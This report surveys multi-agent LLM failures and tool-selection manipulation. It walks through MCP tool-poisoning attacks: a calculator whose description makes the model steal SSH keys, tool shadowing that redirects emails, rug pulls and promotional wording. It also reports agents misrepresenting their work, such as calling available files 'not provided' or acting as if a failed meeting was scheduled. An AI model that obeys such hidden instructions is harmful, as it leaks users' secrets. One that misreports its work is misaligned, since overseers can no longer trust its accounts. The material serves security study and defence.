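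Whether the lead agent contacted anyone depended mostly on how the task was worded. The lead usually asked for documents that another agent held if the task named them, but otherwise it often contacted nobody, although the directory was available. In 46 runs, OpenAI's Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents.

In one of these runs, Codex had to write a memo on an antitrust case. It listed an expert report and a file of sales data as "not provided", so a reader would reasonably conclude that they weren't available, but two agents in the directory had them. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1, because the score depended mainly on the memo's content, and Codex could write most of that from its own files.

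Codex ran on GPT-5.6 models in these tests and sometimes delegated nothing, although models from the same family delegated almost everything in *MS-Eval*. The tasks and software differ too much for a clean comparison, but instructions probably affect delegation at least as much as the model does. A good description in a directory helps little if the orchestrator never consults the directory.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also report that adding new agents to a team often disrupted routing that had worked before. They used software to label most of the runs and checked the important labels by hand. Their study provides better evidence that these failures occur in current systems than it does about how often they occur.

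### What goes wrong in the handover

Even when the orchestrator picks the right agent, the handover can fail. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Agents can't use another department's business systems, so they have to ask a colleague by calling a delegation tool. Each of the 300 tasks involves at least two departments, and the instructions often describe a business goal without saying who should do what.

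The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 42%. On workflow tasks with several stages, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the whole tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 42% of the stages but only 5% of the tasks. The scoring accounts for part of this gap, because one agent's failure fails its stage and every later one, but failures would spread in much the same way in a real company.

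Yu and colleagues describe three ways in which delegation failed:

- **No handover.** An agent in human resources, for example, did its own part of a task but never passed the emails and meetings on to the agent responsible for them.
- **Missing information.** An agent asked a colleague to publish an article in the company's knowledge base but didn't include the text. The colleague asked for it, and the process ended without an answer.
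- **Wrong order.** An agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch, a separate copy of the code, before creating the branch. It created the branch afterwards but never repeated the request. In other cases, a developer agent created the tester's file itself and then delegated the same step, which failed because the file already existed.

Some of the missing handovers may be less serious than the score suggests. All eight agents that carry out business operations have email and calendar tools, so the human resources agent could have sent the email itself. The benchmark still requires a handover because the reference solution includes one. An agent makes a clearer mistake when it ignores explicit instructions to ask a colleague.

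Choosing a better agent can't fix the second and third kinds, since even a perfect tester can't edit a file on a branch that doesn't exist. Many of the knowledge base agent's failures began with an agent earlier in the chain, which may explain why it did much worse when it came late in a task than when it came first.

Stronger models can be worse at dividing the work. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models passed more stages than the smaller one (57% against 53%) but completed fewer whole tasks (15% against 23%). In a typical failure, it sent the required email and scheduled the meeting correctly, then tried to update the knowledge base itself instead of asking the specialist. It didn't have the tools for that, so it couldn't finish the last step.

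Yu and colleagues give examples of these failures, not counts, and delegation wasn't the only problem. GPT-5.4's agent for emails and meetings passed only 10 of its 31 evaluations. In the case Yu and colleagues examine most closely, the agent had the right task and tool but used the wrong calendar ID. After the error message, it continued as if the meeting had been scheduled.

### Where the failure categories come from

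Much of the vocabulary for these failures goes back to Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six experts read about 150 records of multi-agent runs, each more than 15,000 lines long on average, and noted what had gone wrong without deciding on categories in advance. From their notes they developed a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

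- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores its task or role, repeats steps, or doesn't notice that the task is complete.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, one agent withholds information that another needs.
- **Verification:** agents check the result badly or not at all.

Three of the experts tested the definitions by labelling the same runs independently. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with the experts less closely (0.77), then labelled 1,642 runs. The most common failures in the system design group were repeating steps (15.7%), failing to recognise completion (12.4%) and disregarding the task's requirements (11.8%). Agents rarely disregarded their own role (1.5%).

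Misrouting isn't one of the 14 kinds, but the closest are probably disregarding a role and withholding information. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed, and the supervisor didn't ask, so the login failed repeatedly. The supervisor had the right agent but lacked information it needed, as in the incomplete handovers that Yu and colleagues describe.

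Changing a system's design sometimes improved results without a better model. In ChatDev, which simulates a software company, the product chief agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4%.

The percentages in MAST are now mostly of historical interest because they come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The broad groups may last longer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs and reports that 50 runs were enough to find all of its main categories, while the rarest specific failures took thousands. Cemri and colleagues' 150 runs were therefore probably enough to identify the broad groups but may have missed some uncommon failures.

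### How far an error travels

A case from Yu and colleagues shows how an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The task was to update an existing incident report, INC_051, and then coordinate several other agents' work on it. The first agent looked for the report with a tool that takes a different kind of number. When the search found nothing, the agent concluded that the report didn't exist and created a new one, INC_101.

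The later agents then did their jobs properly, but they worked from the wrong report. They updated a personnel case, revised and linked a knowledge base article, sent an email and scheduled a meeting. No agent updated the original report. At least two other models made the same kind of mistake in similar tasks. The new report made the failure look like progress, so it was much more harmful than an ordinary error message would have been.

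Chen, Gu and colleagues studied this kind of spread by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations, in which each stage used the previous result, and introducing one of five faults through the prompt. They ran each fault 30 times and counted a run as a recovery if the final answer was right. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager.

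| Fault | Recovery, plain calculation | Recovery, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The delegated task is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

A failed tool did little harm because the model detected the failure and did the calculation without the tool. When the task was ambiguous, the model had to choose an operation without being told which was meant. It chose correctly in about 30% of runs, but with only 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 47%. In a repeat with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from ambiguity in 33% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 20% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 10%. These differences may well be chance, but there is no sign that greater capability helped.

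Chen, Gu and colleagues describe the five faults as MAST failure modes, but none of the five names is among MAST's 14. Their results are best read as findings about these particular faults.

### Why trying again doesn't help

Many systems respond to a failure by retrying the step. This works for a temporary fault, such as a server that doesn't respond. Retrying didn't repair the hidden faults in *OrchestraBench*, because the false information was still in the context and the model made the same mistake again. It only delayed detection of the problem.

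The same would happen in the meeting example if the agent that looks up Thursday's events wrongly reported that the user had organised the meeting. The orchestrator would send the task to the agent for hosted events, which would delete the meeting. If the orchestrator repeated the request to check the result, it would choose the same agent because it would still be relying on the incorrect report. To correct the mistake, it would have to look up the organiser again.

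Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the model the correct value from the stage before the fault and let it correct itself, it recovered from the hidden faults 67% of the time. When they let it correct itself without that value, recovery fell to 8%, about the same as with no special measures. The model rarely found an error unless it had something reliable to compare with.

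### Longer chains

Chen, Gu and colleagues introduced a fault at the first stage of chains with three to seven stages and counted how many later stages it corrupted. Tool failures corrupted no later stages at any chain length. The other four types of fault corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in three-stage chains and 4.7 in seven-stage chains.

Most of this growth follows from the design. Each stage needs the previous result, so an uncorrected error is bound to affect everything after it. In a chain of *d* stages, the most that a fault could corrupt in this set-up was *d* − 2 later stages, and the three faults that the model never recovered from always reached this maximum. For ambiguous tasks, the results roughly fit a simple formula, where *r* is the recovery rate:

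average spread ≈ (1 − *r*)(*d* − 2)

With *r* = 0.3, this predicts 0.7 corrupted stages in a chain of three and 3.5 in a chain of seven. The measured averages were 0.7 and 3.7. This suggests that when the model didn't resolve the ambiguity at the start, it rarely did so at a later stage.

Real systems may be better or worse than this. A later agent might notice that the faulty result contradicts its own source of information, or might not need that result. But real agents can also send emails and change records along the way, and correcting the final answer doesn't undo those actions. *OrchestraBench* tests neither possibility, since it used a single model for every stage, its tasks were artificial, and all its tests together cost about $4 in model fees.

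### Claims that nobody checks

The runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied had separate agents with their own information, so one agent could have caught another's mistake. But the researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents occasionally repeated a calculation, and sometimes noticed a contradiction but did nothing about it. The software that labelled the runs may have missed some source checks, but they must have been rare.

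In one test, a team of agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one of them could reach the web. Its built-in browsing tool was blocked, so it told the others that it had no access, but it could have fetched a page with a simple command, as another agent with the same access did in a different run. The agent that had asked accepted the claim, and the team failed. An orchestrator can therefore choose the right agent and still get the wrong answer if that agent is mistaken about its own abilities. Trombino and colleagues propose asking agents whether they can help, which would fail here for the same reason.

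Useful results can get lost as well. In another run, a coordinator asked the legal agent for a decision on a customer's discount. The decision came with conditions, including a 7% cap on price increases at renewal. The coordinator never passed the decision to the agent that maintained the customer's record, so the record didn't contain the conditions. Lead agents also often submitted their work before all the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

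Failures like these are hard to find afterwards because nothing crashes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal. It also found that language models given the same evidence attributed the same failure to different causes, which is a reason for caution about automatic labels, including those in MAST.

Some agents made errors easier to spot by stating the limits of their information. In one legal task, an agent began its reply with a few sentences explaining that it had only one email and none of the reports the lead had mentioned. The lead could then look for the reports elsewhere. Other agents in the same position answered from the lead's summary without mentioning that they hadn't seen the documents.

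## Descriptions worded to win selection

Most of the bad descriptions discussed so far were honest mistakes, but a company that charges for each call also has a financial reason to reword its description, since it earns more when models choose its tool. Rewording takes little effort. Suppose two companies offer equivalent tools for declining invitations. One says what its tool does, and the other adds that its tool is the best available and that experts recommend it. If the praise sways the model, the second company gets most of the calls. The user loses little if the tools are equivalent, but gets a worse result if the praised tool is weaker.

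### Why a filter for instructions can miss praise

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes "explicit" tool poisoning, in which a description contains a command that the model mistakes for a legitimate instruction, from "implicit" tool poisoning, in which the description only praises the tool. It argues that existing defences mostly address the explicit kind. A filter can look for instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose, but undeserved praise is much harder to detect because honest descriptions use positive words too. Somebody has to read the code or try the tool to find out whether the praise is deserved.

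*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) similarly argues that defences that check for departures from the user's task can miss this manipulation, because a model that picks the more flatteringly described of two suitable tools is still doing what the user asked.

The two kinds can blend. Ye and colleagues describe two MCP servers, Context7 and Exa, that look up current documentation for programmers. Exa's description praises the quality and freshness of its results and strongly encourages models to use the tool for any programming task, so a model may call Exa's tool even when the user has asked for Context7. The encouragement is close to an instruction, but it concerns only the tool's own use and anyone can read it.

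### Identical tools in a different order

Models favour some tools over equivalent ones even when nobody tries to influence the choice. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models on groups of tools that did the same job. Spreading the selections evenly within each group would have required moving roughly 30 to 40% of them to other tools. Larger models were less biased, and rewording the system prompt changed which tools the models favoured without removing the bias.

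Part of this bias comes from the order in which tools are listed. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured this with test cases from BFCL, each of which has a request and the one tool it needs. They added a copy of the tool, so that the two differed only in position and in a "1" or "2" at the end of the name. GPT-4.1 called the first tool with correct arguments in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 76.7% and 0%.

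The numbers in the names may explain some of this. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) also found that models selected identical tools with these numbered endings at very different rates, and they suspect that the models treat the numbers as a ranking.

Faghih and colleagues ran every case twice, once with the edited description first and once with the original first, to keep order from distorting their tests of wording. If wording had no effect, each version would get about half of the calls, however strongly the model preferred whichever description came first.

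### Which edits work

For each kind of edit, the table shows the ratio of the model's correct uses of the edited tool to its correct uses of the original. Where Faghih and colleagues tried several wordings, the table gives either the range of ratios or the ratio for the wording they later tested on more models.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive claims of effectiveness and priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
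| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Greater length | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Mention of a famous company or person | 1.1–1.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Number of users or admirers | 1.1–1.3 | 1.0 |
| Professional or casual tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Added translation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The most effective assertive wording both claimed that the tool was the best for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible. With GPT-4.1, the claim alone produced a ratio of 4.4 to 1 and the urging alone 3.0 to 1. The claim therefore works without an instruction to use the tool, but works better with one.

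Adding famous names or user numbers to a tool's description doesn't seem to affect Qwen2.5-7B's choices, but tool order may be hiding an effect. With these edits, the model used each version in about 38% of cases, which is half of 76.7%. A model that always took the first tool would produce the same result. The edits were evidently too weak to overcome its preference for the first tool, but they might matter where order has less influence.

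Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits with one another on ten models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Assertive claims worked on all of them. On average, the models correctly used the assertive version in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. The combined edit had a smaller advantage over the original, 56.3% to 18.3%, but it did better than assertive claims alone on half of the models.

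The most extreme results came from o4-mini, a reasoning model. It used the assertive version in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. It also strongly favoured a tool whose description claimed that OpenAI trusted it (76.0% to 8.8%), while the small model ToolACE-2-8B showed almost no preference (41.4% to 41.6%). The three OpenAI models responded most to claims of active maintenance, and most of the open-weight models responded more to usage examples. A publisher therefore can't expect one wording to work equally well on every model.

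The experiment shows that wording can divert calls from one provider to another. Because both tools in each pair were the same, this didn't make the models less accurate, so the experiment can't show whether users get worse results.

### Newer models

Praise in a tool's description still sways at least some models from 2026. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to choose between two tools. Adding four kinds of praise at once to one tool's description raised how often nano chose it from 53% to 96%, and how often mini did from 47% to 90%. A program checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about the tool's abilities, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

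Superlatives were the strongest single kind of praise, adding 31 percentage points for nano and 39 for mini. A checkable technical detail, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, added 28 and 40 points, so it had about as much effect as an empty superlative. On three subject areas that Wang held out for a final test, the combined praise still added 35 and 31 points, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect.

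An earlier, more exploratory experiment in the same paper covered five models. Its promotional descriptions were also longer and hinted at better abilities, and Wang had chosen subject areas where the effect was large. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating the size of the effect.

| Model | Chose the promoted tool | Lead of the first-listed tool when both were neutral |
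|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 60 points |
| o4-mini | 92% | 73 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | 94 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 81% | 60 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | −59 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least responsive to promotion, and no single kind of praise changed its choices much. But it was strongly biased toward the tool listed second.

Larger models may be less affected by order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 much less sensitive to order than small models, and reasoning models almost unaffected. However, that study used multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, and o4-mini's 73-point lead for the first tool suggests that reasoning doesn't always prevent position bias when a model chooses tools.

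None of these experiments included the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it isn't clear how much promotion affects them. In the decoy tests by Anand and Chattaraj, some slightly older hosted models favored tools that sounded needlessly powerful, but Claude Opus 4.8 rarely called decoys of any kind. Most empty praise may well have little effect on the best models, while still easily influencing the small, cheap models that many products use.

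### When praise leads to a worse tool

Wang also tested cases in which the praised tool couldn't do the job. Neither GPT-5.4 model ever chose the tool when it covered the wrong country or language. But when its numerical limit was too low, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%.

In one case, the user wanted to book a meeting for 40 people. One calendar tool allowed 5 attendees and the other 100, and both descriptions stated the limit. Nano chose the smaller tool 5% of the time without praise and 35% with it. In the worst case, which involved a 300 MB file and limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, praise raised the error rate from 50% to 80%. That comparison was already difficult for Nano, perhaps because of the mixed units, and praise seems to do the most damage when the facts take some effort to compare. This breakdown covers only a few tasks, and Wang chose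 it after seeing the data.

### Deliberate attacks on selection

Security researchers have used software to generate descriptions that get a tool selected. They count an attack as successful when the model chooses the attacker's tool.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called ToolHijacker on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker publishes one tool without access to the other tools, the search that produces the shortlist, or the model. The attack succeeds if the tool gets onto the shortlist and the model then selects it. With GPT-4o, it succeeded for 96.4% of requests on MetaTool and 85.1% on ToolBench, where the tool competed with 9,650 legitimate ones. The lowest rate among the eight models was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku. The paper classes the attack as prompt injection, so these figures don't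 show how well praise alone would work.

They also tested five defences and found them all insufficient. The attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time against a defence that trains models to ignore commands in outside text. A detector of unnatural text missed 86% of the malicious descriptions from one version of the attack.

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only attractive tool names, descriptions and parameters, with no injected commands. The attack succeeded 81 to 95% of the time on four models when the attacker knew the agent's field and its usual tools. Without that knowledge, it succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 27B and 77% on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 39% on Qwen2.5 32B and 23% on GPT-4o-mini.

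The malicious tool had parameters for personal details that the system prompt barred the agent from disclosing. The agent usually supplied these details when it called the tool. In the tests with an informed attacker, the three open-weight models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. A rule to reject suspicious tools lowered the informed attacker's success rate by less than 7 percentage points.

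The third attack is meant to make money. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group that surveyed defects in MCP descriptions) consider a company that publishes a paid MCP server and wants models to choose it over five similar ones. They tested eight types of server with five models. Random choice would give the paid server 17% of requests, but blunt praise in its description won nearly all of them. Subtler advertising won 92% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% with DeepSeek-V3, 74% with Qwen3, 63% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% with GPT-4o. Each combination of server and model had only ten requests, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single servers.

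AI judges flagged 37.5% of the descriptions with blunt praise as suspicious, but at most 5% of the subtle ones, compared with 10% of the unedited ones. A judge that looks only for a suspicious tone could let subtle advertising through and block some honest tools.

Advertising may also become less effective when many competing servers use it. In one test in *MPMA*, six of eight competing time servers used advertising. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini chose a server without it every time, and their explanations cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose an advertised server. The test covered only one type of server, so it only hints that the problem will correct itself.

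### Where honest promotion ends

Researchers describe much the same behaviour in very different terms. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists calling a malicious tool "recommended" or "fastest" as an example of preference manipulation. *MPMA* calls the publisher an attacker even if it only wants more paying customers. Sneh and colleagues compare the effect to search engine optimisation, in which websites compete to rank high in search results. Faghih and colleagues see both a useful way for developers to promote their tools and a weakness that others can exploit.

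The argument for tolerating such wording is that good descriptions also win selection. Adding usage examples was one of the edits that gained calls, and it is also standard advice for helping models use a tool. In the earlier MCP survey, servers with improved descriptions won 72% of requests against equivalent ones, and few people would call that an attack. A claim that a tool is the fastest may also be true. However, an agent's user may never see the description that decided the choice, and so may have no chance to discount it as a shopper can discount an advertisement.

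A registry can't observe a publisher's intention, so it would be more practical to judge each statement in a description by whether it helps the model choose correctly and whether someone could prove it false. For example, "Allows up to 100 attendees" meets both criteria. A registry could remove general praise, which meets neither, without losing useful information.

Publishers are unlikely to stop by themselves. Wang explains why with a simple model of two equivalent tools. Suppose praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by κ. If one publisher adds praise and the other doesn't, the first one's share of calls rises from 1/2 to κ/(κ + 1). Measured against its fair share of 1/2, the gain is

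(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

Nano's κ was about 23, which gives a gain of 92%, and Mini's was about 10, which gives 82%. A publisher whose competitor already uses praise gains just as much by adding it, because its share returns to 1/2. Each publisher therefore benefits from using praise unless it costs nearly as much as a fair share of the calls is worth. When both use it, each gets half the calls, as before, but the model has worse information.

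### Choosing by track record

Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording can solve the problem, because nothing guarantees that a tool's description matches what it does. They propose giving models a separate source of information about how each tool has behaved. Other agents would report their experience, and a trusted organisation or a decentralised system would combine the reports. They haven't built or tested such a system.

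Publishers can sway models by inventing track records for their tools. GPT-4.1, for example, called a tool more often when its description claimed a large number of users. A real track record would have to reach the model through a channel that publishers can't write to, and the system would have to stop publishers from submitting false reports.

Popularity would also be a poor substitute for quality. If praise in a tool's description wins it more calls, the number of calls would reflect that praise while appearing objective. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that agents' choices became concentrated when they saw a list ordered by other agents' recommendations. The order of the list may explain some of this effect, but early luck could still give a tool a lasting advantage. Records of whether tools completed their tasks would be more informative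 than records of use, but new tools would have none, and the records could mislead if a publisher changed a tool after it had earned a good one.

Wang suggests a more modest change, in which registries list abilities and limits in standard fields, hide promotional text from the model and vary the order of tools. On tasks with a numerical limit, nano chose the adequate tool 49% of the time when ordinary descriptions praised the weaker tool, 75% when the praise appeared beside standard fields, and 88% with the fields alone. With ordinary descriptions and no praise, the rate was 84%, so for nano most of the benefit came from weakening the effect of praise.

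Standard fields are easier to check than prose, but a publisher can still enter a false limit. To prevent this, someone would have to test the tool or, as Ye and colleagues propose, generate its description from the code. The other measures Wang tried were less dependable. A "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of five models but hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, and a system-prompt warning about commercial partners made a clear difference only for Claude.

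## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Hidden instructions in a tool's description can do harm even if the model never calls that tool, unlike praise, which works only if the model calls it. The model reads every tool's description before it calls anything, so a hidden instruction in a simple calculator's description, for instance, can change who receives the user's emails.

### The calculator that took private files

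Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning". Invariant Labs, which makes security software for AI agents, built an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also had an unnecessary text parameter, and its description contained hidden instructions to read two private files and put their contents in that parameter. The files held login details for other services and an SSH key, which gives access to other computers.

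The researchers connected the server to the code editor Cursor and asked for a sum. The model read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers, without telling the user. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a shortened version in which the key wasn't visible, so the call looked like ordinary addition.

Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the notification, points out on the personal site lbeurerkellner that the attack injected no code. The model followed the text, and Cursor carried out the model's calls.

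In this demonstration, the model sent the data out by calling the poisoned tool. *Jumping the line*, an article that the security company Trail of Bits published soon afterwards, shows that the call isn't necessary. The article calls this "line jumping" because the text takes effect as soon as the application loads the tool list. In its example, a tool's description contained a false rule about how to write commands on the user's computer. Any command that followed the rule would also have opened the user's files to every other account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other applications that Trail of Bits tested applied the rule when they used other tools.

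Trail of Bits argues that this defeats two of MCP's safeguards. Users are supposed to approve each call, but the text influences the model before there is a call to approve. MCP also keeps servers from communicating directly, but the model reads text from all of them and can carry data from one to another. Approval is also a weak safeguard when people ask an assistant about things they don't know well, since they may not recognise a harmful command.

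### Direct poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Poisoned descriptions differ in which tool they affect and when they appear:

- **Direct poisoning** affects the use of the poisoned tool itself. If a malicious publisher offered `delete_event`, its description could require the model to send the user's whole calendar along with each deletion.
- **Tool shadowing** affects a different, trusted tool. The description of a weather tool could contain a rule that every declined invitation must also go to an outside address. The model would call the genuine `decline_invitation`, and the weather tool would never run.
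- **A rug pull** is a change that the publisher makes after the user has approved the tool. For example, `delete_event` could work honestly for months before its description or behaviour changed.

Invariant Labs demonstrated shadowing in Cursor with two servers, one offering a trusted email tool and the other a malicious calculator. The model sent every email to the researchers' address, even when the user had named another recipient. The changed recipient was visible only in the arguments of the email tool call. Combined with a rug pull, the attack would let a server that the user approved long ago redirect emails without its own tools ever being called.

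A rug pull is hard to tell from an ordinary update, because honest publishers also change their tools to add features and fix poor descriptions.

### MCPTox, the early baseline

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large measurement of how often tool poisoning works. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. With the help of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, they wrote 1,348 test cases, each of which paired a harmless request with a poisoned tool. (The paper's breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497, so the exact number is uncertain.)

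The model saw the poisoned tool alongside the server's real ones. An attack counted as a success if the model requested a harmful call to one of the real tools, whether or not the call would have worked. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, the attack counted as a failure, although the description might still have manipulated the model. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures.

The "20 agents" in the study are 16 models, four of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. It was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%), and lowest for Qwen3-14B without reasoning (5.1%). Attacks meant to change an argument, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks meant to make the model use an unrelated tool (27 to 37%). That may be because a call with one altered argument still looks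 like what the user asked for.

When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the hidden instruction. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, explicitly refused in less than 3% of cases. If a model overlooks one hidden instruction without recognising the attack, it may still follow the next. Recognising the attack would give it a reason to reject both.

A stray command in a tool description often has no effect. MCPTox tested this with commands from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides them in tool results, by moving them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, 0.1% of the moved commands worked, compared with 41.8% of MCPTox's own attacks. The paper suggests that a model will act on a command in a description only if the command is connected to the user's task.

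They also conclude that more capable models are often more exposed, because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strongest for reasoning. Turning it on raised the rate for all four Qwen3 models, and their average rose from 15% to about 45%. The evidence on size is less consistent. With reasoning on, the rates were 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

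### The cross-framework study

Most developers connect models to tools through an agent framework, a software library that handles the messages between them. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether these frameworks offer any protection. They used 11 frameworks and, as a baseline, OpenAI's programming interface without a framework, which they count as a twelfth. In July 2026, they ran every combination of these 12 with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs.

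Each run had an honest server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and recorded everything it received.

Shaikh and Montaruli found 2,113 vulnerable runs and report an overall success rate of 22.9%. That rate is based on 9,215 runs. Using all 9,720 would give 21.7%, but the researchers excluded 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 that they skipped, mostly because four frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5. The exclusion is reasonable, since a run that never took place provides no evidence of resistance, and it makes little difference. The rate would be 22.4% if every error counted as resistance and 24.9% if every error counted as a successful attack.

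What counts as a successful attack matters more. The study separates three grades of evidence:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of vulnerable runs | Share of all 9,215 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The agent contacted that server without sending the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a harmful tool call, but no contact followed | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

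Confirmed theft was therefore rare, partly because of the set-up. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs without contact, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call but never made a web request. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 of these runs, the agent only read a planted file. The 2.8% probably understates how often an attacker would have obtained data, and the 22.9% includes some runs in which no data left the computer.

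### Large differences between models

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Mistral Large 3, 43.7% |
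| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5 was vulnerable in 2 of 465 runs, and Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493. When the researchers repeated the whole test, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 6.5% of individual runs had a different result. The order of the three best Claude models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and most of the others is too large to be due to chance.

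Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason. A model that recognises an attack may still fail to resist it, however. In four of its ten vulnerable runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Four runs out of 527 is very few, but *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which described the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but concluded that it was better to proceed.

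### Whether the surrounding software helps

None of the frameworks checks tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the twelve set-ups, including the one without a framework, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. A chi-squared test found no evidence of a real difference among them (p = 0.91), but the test assumes independent runs, and these reused the same models and scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore treat the result as descriptive. Rates for particular models also varied more than these averages, with Llama 4 Maverick's varying by 36.5 percentage points across the nine set-ups.

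Two frameworks did better for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused an honest tool's name, so 250 runs stopped before the model received anything, and these counted as resistance. Without those runs, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the others, although that figure covers a different mix of scenarios.

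The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely carried out the outgoing requests that the model made. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 as a secure framework on this basis. They didn't measure how well the frameworks handle harmless tasks, so AG2 may also have failed to carry out calls that users wanted.

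Finished applications seem to differ more than frameworks do. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks on seven applications in November 2025. All four worked in Cursor. Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code each blocked three and partly resisted one. Cline blocked three but ran a remote script. Langflow blocked one and partly resisted the other three.

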